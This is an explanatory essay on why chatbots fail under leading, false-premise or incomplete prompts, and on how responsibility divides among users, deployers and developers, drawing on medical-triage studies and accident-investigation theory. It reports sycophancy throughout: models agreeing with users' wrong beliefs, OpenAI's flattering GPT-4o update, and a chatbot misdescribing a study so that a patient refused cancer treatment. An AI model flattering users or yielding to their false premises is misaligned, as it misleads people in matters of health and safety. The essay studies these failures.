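# Failures Under Misleading Prompts: Dividing Responsibility Between Users, Deployers and Developers

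## Misleading prompts and the people who could prevent the failures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a typed question or instruction, called a prompt. If the prompt hints at the reply the person hopes for, assumes something untrue or omits a fact that matters, the answer often follows the wording and is wrong. A prompt that pushes a model towards a wrong answer in this way is a misleading prompt, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

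A 52-year-old man whose chest has felt tight all week types, "Work has been awful and my chest feels tight. Could this be stress?" He does not mention that the tightness comes on when he climbs stairs and fades when he rests, because he has not connected the two. Stress does cause chest tightness, so answering "quite possibly" and suggesting some breathing exercises fits what he typed. But that answer is dangerous for him, because tightness that comes with effort is a typical sign of angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. Most doctors would have asked about effort early on.

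In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In some versions, a friend or relative played the symptoms down. Where two levels of urgency were both medically reasonable, that remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Where only one level was right, it had no significant effect. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after such a remark, 30 stayed within what the physicians accepted. Barely half of all shifts were towards less urgent care.

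### Leading questions, false premises and missing facts

The man's question misleads in two ways at once: it suggests an answer, and it omits a fact.

A leading prompt signals which answer the user expects or wants, as in "This is just stress, right?" Small changes in wording can affect the answer in ways few users could predict. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, including whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Either option was defensible, so any change in the answers came from the wording. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", the share of yes answers was 24 percentage points higher on average than for the neutral question, and it was higher in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models seemed to resist the more obvious "Luna is the better choice, right?", answering yes less often than to the neutral question.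 A hesitant "maybe?" also drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. A user who avoids the obvious leading question may therefore still lead the model. The study measures how much wording changes answers when neither is wrong, so it leaves open how often leading prompts cause errors.

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question, as in "Since heart trouble never starts before 60, what else makes a chest feel tight?" A good answer has to reject the assumption first. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false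 claims overall and 37–70% at the strongest level.

Those models date from 2025, and more recent ones seem to do better. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any new symptom. Across nine models, the patient's belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the belief was wrong but close to the truth, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the two consumer models in the test. When the disease was invented, the rates were zero and 2.8%. The better models mostly catch absurd premises but still sometimes accept plausible ones, which real patients are more likely to hold.

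An underspecified prompt omits facts the model needs to answer well. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example "What should I take for a headache?" The question is easy to understand, but the right answer depends on who is asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, distinguish such prompts from ambiguous ones. A reader can find both meanings of an ambiguous request in its wording, but nothing in the wording of an underspecified prompt shows that a fact is missing. The user seldom knows which facts the model lacks, and the model can assume them and answer confidently.

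In tests on logic problems with two facts missing, models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Models also guess correctly often enough to hide the problem. One mid-sized model chose the right answer to roughly 60–70% of medical questions from incomplete information. These failures come from missing input, which *When to Stop Asking* (2026) distinguishes from gaps in a model's knowledge. A model can have all the knowledge in the cardiology textbooks and still fail the man with the tight chest because nobody mentioned the stairs.

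Deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards are a separate problem. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists malicious instructions separately from misleading information and missing context.

### Why the wording moves the answer

Part of the explanation is how developers build these systems. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a document, using a vast quantity of text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". The model's answer is a likely continuation of the prompt. When people write to each other, a question about stress tends to get a reply about stress, and a reply tends to accept whatever the question assumes. If the question rests on a mistake, a likely continuation will therefore often repeat it.

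Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, isolated the effect of framing by giving three small open models the same sentences and evidence and changing only the instruction, for instance from looking for support to looking for contradiction. Both the models' judgements and the evidence they selected changed. Consumer chatbots run on far larger models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how big the effect is there.

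In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. Some of the scores come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, agreement itself raises the reward. This is likely to produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

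Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the procedure.) In their idealised account, training reweights every possible answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Agreement with a false belief increases exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight, e^(β × reward), than the correcting ones, where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20 of 100 answers before this stage, and agreeing answers carry twice the weight of corrections. Afterwards it agrees in about 33 of 100. If it had agreed in only 1 of 100, the same weights would have raised that to about 2. So the training changes the model most where it was undecided. The ChatGPT Health result is similar in that answers changed in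 the close cases but little in the clear ones, though that experiment could not reveal the cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), finds that people favour agreement less than this account suggests. In three datasets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result. The margin was often widest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. But for mistaken claims about morals and personal relations, it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, and was slightly negative in a dataset that sampled raters across five countries. The pressure towards agreement depends a good deal on which people the developer asks and how it asks them.

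### What the user, the deployer and the developer each control

The user words the prompt, then decides whether to check the answer elsewhere and whether to act on it. Unlike the deployer and the developer, the user also has the facts of the case, but often doesn't know which ones matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that people may not volunteer the context a health question needs. In its interviews, lay users valued a model that asked for that context, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

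The deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use in a product or service, such as a clinic with a symptom checker on its website or an insurer with a claims assistant. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It also decides what the product asks before answering, what warnings appear and what background about the user is sent with the question. It usually knows who its customers are and why they use the product. It usually cannot retrain the model, but its choices can still change how much the model agrees with the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A deployer that personalises its chatbot could cause such a rise without any change to the model or the user's wording.

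The developer selects the model's training data and reward signals, tests the model and decides whether to release it. It can also train the model directly against sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows the extent of this control. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI released it although some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Within days, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt and restored the earlier model. Users could not have done any of this, or known that a change in the reward signals was behind the flattery.

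The developer's knowledge has gaps too. It can measure how a model behaves across thousands of test questions without knowing a particular user's circumstances. *When to Stop Asking* observes that medical benchmarks have largely assumed complete information, so the developer's tests may also miss the problem altogether.

One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Union's AI Act defines the roles slightly differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, so a firm that builds and sells a chatbot on top of someone else's model counts as one. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The man at home with his tight chest is therefore not a deployer, but a self-employed doctor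 who typed the same question at work could be.

### Causing, preventing and paying

People arguing about these failures tend to conflate who caused the failure, who should prevent the next one, and who should pay for the harm.

The question of what caused a failure concerns the past and usually has several true answers. If the man stays at home and has a heart attack, his omission, the lack of follow-up questions in the answer, and his decision not to pursue the matter all contributed. If any one of these had been different, he might have reached a doctor in time.

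Responsibility for preventing future failures depends on who can act and how difficult it would be for them. Advice to "mention all relevant symptoms" helps only a user who already suspects that the stairs are relevant. A product that asks whether the tightness comes with effort reaches everyone who types a similar question, including people who have never read advice on prompting. The party best placed to prevent such failures may have done nothing wrong in the earlier case.

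Leaving open the question of who pays for a failure is in practice a decision that the user pays. The loss stays with the injured person and the family unless a rule moves it to a company or an insurer.

A case that Manoranjan and colleagues recount shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, came to believe from a chatbot's answers that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse, so he refused it. His son obtained opinions from two doctors whose own study the chatbot had cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley relented too late and died of the cancer. He had better advice available, which adds to his share of the responsibility regardless of what he had typed, but the false account of the study came from the model. Neither fact settles whether a different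 design would have stopped the exchange early, or who should bear the family's loss.

Three positions recur in the debate. The first holds the user responsible because the user chose the words, alone knew the facts and made the final decision. This position is most persuasive when the user had a clear warning or withheld something obviously important, and weakest when recognising the important fact requires the expertise the user was seeking.

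On a second view, the developer is responsible for the failure because it built a model that misleading prompts can sway. People asked each other leading questions long before chatbots existed, so a product for the general public should be able to handle them. But a model must often agree with users because they are often right, and training cannot supply facts that only the user has.

The third position holds each party responsible for what it could have changed. Germani and Spitale defend a version of shared responsibility. Dividing responsibility by control fits how knowledge and power are spread among users, deployers and developers, but it requires first establishing how much each party could have changed and how much money or effort that would have taken.

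## Tracing a failure to the prompt, the model or the reading of the answer

Suppose the man with the tight chest gets the answer "quite possibly", does his breathing exercises and has a heart attack two days later. His family can't tell from the chat log alone what went wrong. The log contains a leading question and a bad answer, but the model might have answered a neutral question just as badly, or it might have answered the same leading question well on another try. An investigator can find out by asking the model the question again in different wordings and counting how often the answer is wrong.

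### Rerunning the conversation

The investigator needs the whole conversation, the system prompt, any user profile the product attached and the exact version of the model. The user can usually save only the visible messages, so the deployer or the developer has to supply the rest before the company retires the model. Even researchers lose track of versions. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested four commercial models on dementia care, but the GPT-5 version it records may not be the one that gave the answers. It lists Mistral's model only as "mistral-large-latest", a label that points to a different model after each new release.

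The next step is to write a neutral and complete version of the prompt. For the man it might read, "My chest has felt tight all week. It comes on when I climb stairs and fades when I rest. Work has also been awful. What could be causing the tightness, and how soon should I see a doctor?" This version drops the suggestion that stress is the cause but keeps the remark about work, because it is true and a doctor would want to know it. It also adds the detail about the stairs, so it is worth running a third version that is neutral but still leaves that detail out. If removing the suggestion is enough to improve the answers, the leading question caused the failure, but if they improve only when the stairs are mentioned, the cause was the missing fact.

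The investigator also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. A model that hasn't been told about the stairs can still answer well, by asking about effort or by advising the man to have his chest checked soon. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut medical prompts short, then reviewed a sample to see which had become unanswerable and which a model could still answer. How safe the models appeared also depended on whether a human or a model from the same provider scored the answers. Scorers should therefore not know which prompt produced which answer.

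Each version then needs many runs, every one in a fresh conversation with the product's normal settings. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce both good and bad answers. Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* reports a test in which researchers entered each of 45 patients' cases ten times into each of 22 ChatGPT versions. Ten runs per case are plenty for estimating an average over 45 cases but too few for judging a single case. With five runs, the number in the dementia study, a prompt that fails 38% of the time would produce five good answers about 9% of the time. A prompt that fails 8% of the time would produce at least one bad answer about 34% of the time.

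### Eight errors against 38

Here is an example with invented numbers. To keep it simple, both prompts mention the stairs and differ only in whether they suggest stress. The investigator runs each 100 times. The neutral prompt leads to 8 bad answers and the leading prompt to 38, a difference of 30 percentage points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap of that size, since the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way:

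0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.11

The 8 errors on the neutral prompt occurred even though the user did everything right. At most 8 of the 38 errors on the leading prompt would also have occurred with neutral wording, so at least 30 of them (79%) occurred because of the leading wording. The leading wording probably caused the man's bad answer too, though nobody can tell whether he would have received it anyway.

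Assigning 79% of the responsibility to the user would be a mistake. To see why, suppose the investigator gives the same two prompts to another model.

| Bad answers in 100 runs (invented) | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 38 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 |

Rewording the prompt for model A prevents 30 errors, and keeping the leading prompt but switching to model B prevents 28. Holding the user responsible for the 30 and the developer of model A for the 28 would assign 58 errors when only 38 occurred. The total is too high because most of these errors required both a leading prompt and a model susceptible to it, so the 30 errors reflect the combined effect of the two. Dividing responsibility for them depends on other facts, such as whether the user could have known that his wording mattered and whether the developer of model A could reasonably have built something like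 model B.

Real models differ in the same way. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 cases, built from clinical guidance, in which a simulated caregiver seeks advice for an older parent, a child or an animal. The facts about the patient stayed the same while the caregiver's wording changed. In one version, the caregiver asked and followed up neutrally. In another, the caregiver said they preferred a treatment that was worse for the patient. The researchers took the cases that a model first answered appropriately under neutral wording and counted how many went wrong within five turns, each consisting of one message and its reply.

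The effect of this kind of pressure depends on the model. When the caregiver wanted the worse treatment, the failure rate was higher than under neutral wording by about 30 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 3.9% to 33.9%), 51 for Claude Sonnet 5 (from 19.3% to 70.2%) and 10 for Kimi K2.5 (from 27.5% to 37.5%). Although Kimi K2.5 had the smallest rise, it wasn't the safest model, since it failed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol under both kinds of wording.

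Mishra and colleagues also had the caregiver press for the *better* treatment, and the error rates stayed close to the neutral ones, so insistence alone did not cause the errors. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the answers. On the conversations that two medical trainees also reviewed, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 points according to GPT-6 Luna's ratings, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees' ratings.

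### Matching the earlier turns as well

In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had gone wrong in 7.1% of cases after the caregiver's opening message and in 42.0% after one follow-up. An investigator who reran only the opening message would have missed most of the failures. Rerunning only the last message is no better, because the model's answer depends on everything before it. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 conversations drawn from real patients' questions. The rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn, and one wrong answer made another 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. The error that hurt someone may have entered the conversation several messages earlier, sometimes as a user's mistake that the model then carried into its advice.

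A neutral rerun should therefore have as many turns as the original. Otherwise it changes both the content and the number of the user's messages, and the number can matter by itself. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, August 2026) separated the two effects in eight models, using decision problems that reveal common errors of judgement, such as anchoring (the pull of the first number someone mentions) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long things take). Each model faced each problem with no earlier user message, with a neutral one, and with one in which the user reasoned in a biased way. The 24,300 biased messages covered every pairing of nine biases in the user with nine in the model.

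To measure bias, the researchers gave the model the same problem in a plain framing and in a slanted one. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two answers from their reference values, the size of the bias is

|m| = |d₁ − d₂| / max(d₁, d₂)

Distances of 2 and 4, for instance, give a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means that both answers were equally far from their reference values. The total effect of a biased message then splits into two parts:

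biased turn − no turn = (neutral turn − no turn) + (biased turn − neutral turn)

The first bracket is the effect of having any earlier turn, and the second is the effect of that turn's biased content. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.350 with no earlier turn, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. The presence of an earlier turn therefore added 0.086, and the biased content took away 0.035. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would wrongly conclude that the user's biased reasoning had made the model more biased, by 0.051.

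A user's bias did not generally bring out the same bias in the model. A neutral earlier message raised the score in seven of the eight models, and making that message biased lowered it in six, though in one of the six the drop was small enough to be chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, since adding an earlier message lowered its score by 0.101 and making the message biased raised it by 0.037. The planning fallacy was also an exception, because biased content tended to strengthen it in every model.

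Weerasekara and colleagues suspect that an openly biased message triggers resistance that the models learned in training. That would fit Parikh's finding that many newer models resist the obvious "right?" but follow subtler hints. However, the eight models are old, such as GPT-4o, and the experiment covers only one earlier exchange. The paper's main text and appendix also describe the scoring differently, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. The result is compatible with that of Mishra and colleagues, in whose study caregivers kept asking for one particular wrong action. A user who only reasons badly in front of a model may affect it quite differently from one who tells it what to recommend.

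### Checking whether the user followed the answer

The harm also depends on what the user did after reading the answer. If the chatbot told the man to see a doctor that day and he went to bed instead, the wording of his question hardly matters. Or he might have received a list of five possible causes, with angina third, and remembered only the muscle strain at the top.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can separate what goes wrong before the answer from what goes wrong after it. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults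 in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 responses.

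When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Among people using the same models, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right course of action. The control group, who used a search engine, did no better or worse at choosing what to do, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have. So the chatbot users understood their situation less well than people with a search engine, although the models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the full text.

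The researchers also searched the conversations to see whether a relevant condition had come up at all.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | Model alone | Model mentioned it to the user | User named it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The three models lost 29, 32 and 18 points between the first column and the second, in cases where the user never saw a relevant condition. They lost at least another 31, 32 and 38 points between the second column and the third, in cases where a relevant condition had appeared on the screen but the user did not name it. So for every model, at least half of the loss came after the model had mentioned something relevant, and better prompts could not have directly recovered that half.

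The losses after the answer are partly due to the quality of the models' suggestions, not just to careless reading. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly above the rate for the models' suggestions. In its summary of the study, the University of Oxford (2026) reports that users struggled to tell good information from bad in the mix they received. A layperson has little basis for choosing when about two-thirds of the suggestions are wrong. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between the models' suggestions and participants' final answers, because an answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, which favours the models' longer lists.

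Losses that occur before the model answers also have mixed causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked, and nine never did. Several participants narrowed the answers they could get by relying on closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which is almost exactly what the man with the tight chest typed. One user seems to have held facts back on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

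The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, the answer expanded on a single term that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

In the most alarming case, two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to small changes in wording. They may be right, but we can't tell from one answer to each message whether the wording or chance made the difference. Running each message a hundred times would show which it was. Either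 way, it is hard to blame the user who got the bad advice, since that person described the symptoms about as well as the other.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people when an investigator wants to find out what users take away from a model's reply. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their scores on particular scenarios had no relation to real people's scores. Exam questions were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Simulated users are still useful for testing how a model responds to a given message, which is how Mishra and colleagues used them.

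### Whether the result holds for newer models

Participants in this experiment used the three chatbots between August and October 2024, and far better models have since replaced them all. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with 2026 models. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a 220-person trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences that addresses the same problem and is due to end in July 2027, but it uses GPT-4o. Huazhong University of Science and Technology finished a much larger trial in July 2025, with 6,360 participants according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Veeva's page of the same title describes comparing people who used the DeepSeek chatbot with people who used a search engine and with the model alone. Those comparisons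 are needed to check the British result, but the university does not seem to have published its findings.

The closest recent evidence comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. One version, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four were instructed to draw out more information, and their accuracy was on average 27.57% higher. The users had no training in prompting, so part of what looks like a user's failure to mention symptoms depends on whether the product asks clarifying questions.

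That accuracy figure rests on a much smaller group, since only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases. A case counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five. Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnoses, not what its users believed after reading them, so their study covers only the losses before the answer. Stronger models have probably reduced those losses since 2024. There is less reason to assume they have reduced the losses after the answer, because a model can include the right diagnosis in a list where the user may overlook it. For a failure in 2026, the investigator has to ask the user, or the family, how they understood the answer.

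## Deciding whether a prompting mistake is the user's fault

Suppose the reruns show that the man with the tight chest would probably have received good advice if he had mentioned the stairs. His omission then helped cause the failure, but that doesn't make it his fault. Accident investigators in hospitals, aviation and nuclear power have long had to distinguish cause from fault, and much of their method also applies to chatbots.

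### The person approach and the system approach

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) described two ways of explaining an accident. The person approach is to look for a failing in whoever made the error, such as forgetfulness or carelessness, and try to correct it with posters, retraining, discipline or the threat of a lawsuit. The system approach is to assume that people make errors, and to look for the conditions that led to this one and the reasons no safeguard caught it. On the person approach, the man should have described his symptoms better, and the remedy is a page of prompting tips. Someone taking the system approach would ask why the stairs never came up between his message and his decision to stay at home.

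The choice of accident model tends to determine who is blamed. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that a model's assumptions shape what an investigation finds. For example, the Domino model of the 1930s represents an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person, so an investigator who uses it will usually blame a person.

Reason admits that blame is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and, in Britain at least, is legally convenient. But he argues that it seldom fits the facts, citing a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless. That figure describes trained mechanics in the 1990s, so it doesn't show what share of bad prompts are blameless. His other argument, that the same circumstances lead different people to make similar errors, applies better to prompting. In the transcripts that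 Bean and colleagues read closely, many users at first left out relevant facts that they had in writing. Other people would probably have done much the same.

Reason uses "active failures" for the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, and "latent conditions" for weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers have built into it, sometimes years earlier. *Unreliable numbers* describes how design errors in software can act as latent conditions by leading an operator into an error, failing to warn of it, or making it harder to recover from. A chatbot could have all three weaknesses. Nothing in the blank text box shows the man that effort matters, the answer includes no warning that information is missing, and if he writes again, the model may build on its first guess. Nobody can predict which user will leave out which fact, but a developer can find and fix weaknesses like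 these before anyone is hurt.

Reason famously compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm usually follows only when the holes in several slices line up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does not ask about effort in 40% of conversations like the man's, and that a notice about emergency symptoms does not appear in 20%. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% of such conversations.

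It is doubtful that a chatbot's safeguards fail independently. If the same model decides whether to show the notice, a message that suggests stress may defeat both defences at once, and the joint failure rate could be as high as 20%. The reassuring answer may also make the man less inclined to ring a doctor, which is the last defence. One misleading prompt can therefore weaken several safeguards, so a company that judges its protection by the number of safeguards may overestimate it.

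### Slips, mistakes and violations

*Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* quotes Reason's definition of error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal". The actions may fail because a sound plan was carried out badly or because the plan itself was wrong.

A slip is a fault in execution, as when a father asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 14 kg but types 41. A lapse is similar but involves memory, as when he means to add that the child had a dose two hours ago but forgets.

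A mistake is a faulty plan that the person carries out as intended. The man leaves out the stairs because he thinks they have nothing to do with his chest. False premises are also mistakes, since the user believes them. So are most leading questions from people who don't know that the wording matters.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. For example, suppose a hospital requires its doctors to include the patient's latest kidney test result whenever they ask a chatbot about a dose, and a doctor leaves it out to save time. People at home rarely commit violations when they write prompts, because hardly any rules apply to them beyond terms of use that few have read.

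Each kind of error needs a different remedy. Telling people to take more care may prevent some slips, and a product can catch others by repeating the child's weight and asking the father to confirm it. Neither measure helps the man, who could check his message three times and still see nothing wrong with it. He needs someone or something to ask him about effort. For the doctor's error, the sensible first step is to find out why people skip the rule.

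### From "user error" to "use error"

Don Norman, the cognitive scientist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, puts much of the responsibility for users' errors on designers. In Typotheque's interview *Don Norman, Usability Expert*, he recalls studying nuclear and aviation accidents and concluding that designers who wanted to cause errors could hardly have done better. In PSNet's *Conversation with Donald Norman, PhD*, he adds that parts that work well separately can form a far more error-prone system. The same could easily happen with a chatbot. A plain text box and a stored user profile may each seem harmless, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that combining them can make a model more sycophantic. Operators can still share the blame when the design is bad. After a New York ferry crash that Norman discusses in an essay, federal investigators faulted both the captain and the design.

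Makers and regulators of medical devices have moved closer to Norman's view and now usually write "use error" instead of "user error". The US regulator's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2016), defines a use error as something the user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The error must also have some cause besides device failure and be at least potentially harmful, but the user need not have been careless. IEC (2020), the international standards body for electrical equipment, links use errors to inadequate usability and notes that less skilled people, including patients, now operate the devices.

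The man's omission fits most of the FDA's definition of use error, but it may not fit the part about the manufacturer's expectations. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't prescribe a correct way to describe a symptom, and by now it should know that people leave things out. An omission the developer expects is ordinary use, and if the product handles it badly, the failure looks more like a fault in the product than a use error.

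Device makers do not have to design for what the IEC calls "abnormal use", which must be both deliberate and beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. The IEC's examples are sabotage, reckless use and deliberate disregard of safety information. A deliberate act that a simple design change would have prevented doesn't qualify. Under this definition, a company can't dismiss a bad prompt as abnormal use merely because the user chose the words. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA's revision of August 2026 adopted similar wording and left the central framework intact.

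### Why instructions to users come last

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the ways of reducing a risk. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe. If that is impossible, it should add protective measures such as guards and alarms. It should turn to information for users, including warnings, instructions and training, only if the risk is still too high. The man's chatbot may not legally be a medical device, but ISO (2019) describes the process as suitable for other products too.

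| Type of control | Medical device | Rough chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A connector that cannot fit the wrong part | A symptom checker that gives no assessment until the user has answered a question about effort |
| Protective measure | A low-battery alert | An emergency notice whenever someone mentions chest tightness |
| Information for users | A caution in the manual | A tip to mention all relevant symptoms |

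The FDA gives practical reasons for the order. Warnings and training work only if users remember them or look them up, but the label may not be at hand, and people forget their training over time. A connector that won't fit the wrong port protects everyone, including people who are tired or have never opened the manual. Experiments are needed to show how much warnings change what chatbot users do, but the ranking gives companies a reason to look at the design first.

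The chatbot examples are weaker than the device examples. A connector can make a wrong connection physically impossible, but a user can still answer a question about effort wrongly, and a form covers only the facts its designers thought of. An open-ended chatbot answers questions about chest symptoms, leases and tax returns, and nobody can write a compulsory form for all of them. General chatbots will therefore probably have to rely more on information for users than infusion pumps do. Even for devices, the FDA says the manufacturer should also update the labels and any training unless a design change completely removes the possibility of error.

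The FDA's rules for testing a finished medical device would suit chatbots well. Under those rules, test participants should represent the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Participants may have the instructions if real users would, but nobody should tell them to read the instructions. A developer that tests its chatbot only with well-written prompts learns little about how it will handle the prompts people write at home.

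### The nearest person as a crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in accidents with automated systems, the nearest human often absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the system, even though that person had little control.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems but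 wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. Yet a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to an inquiry that stops there. For the man with the tight chest, a fluent answer about stress is rather like the full tank, because it gives him no sign that something is missing. A standing notice to check important answers puts him in much the same position as the safety driver in another of Elish's cases, a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had to watch the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, it was the driver who might face criminal charges.

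Still, a chatbot user often has more control than a reactor operator during an alarm. The man chose his own words and had days to ring a doctor. The crumple zone idea fits best when the user couldn't have seen the danger, as with the small wording changes Parikh tested, and poorly when the user read and ignored a prominent warning in the answer. To tell these cases apart, an investigator can list what the user could see and change at each point in the conversation.

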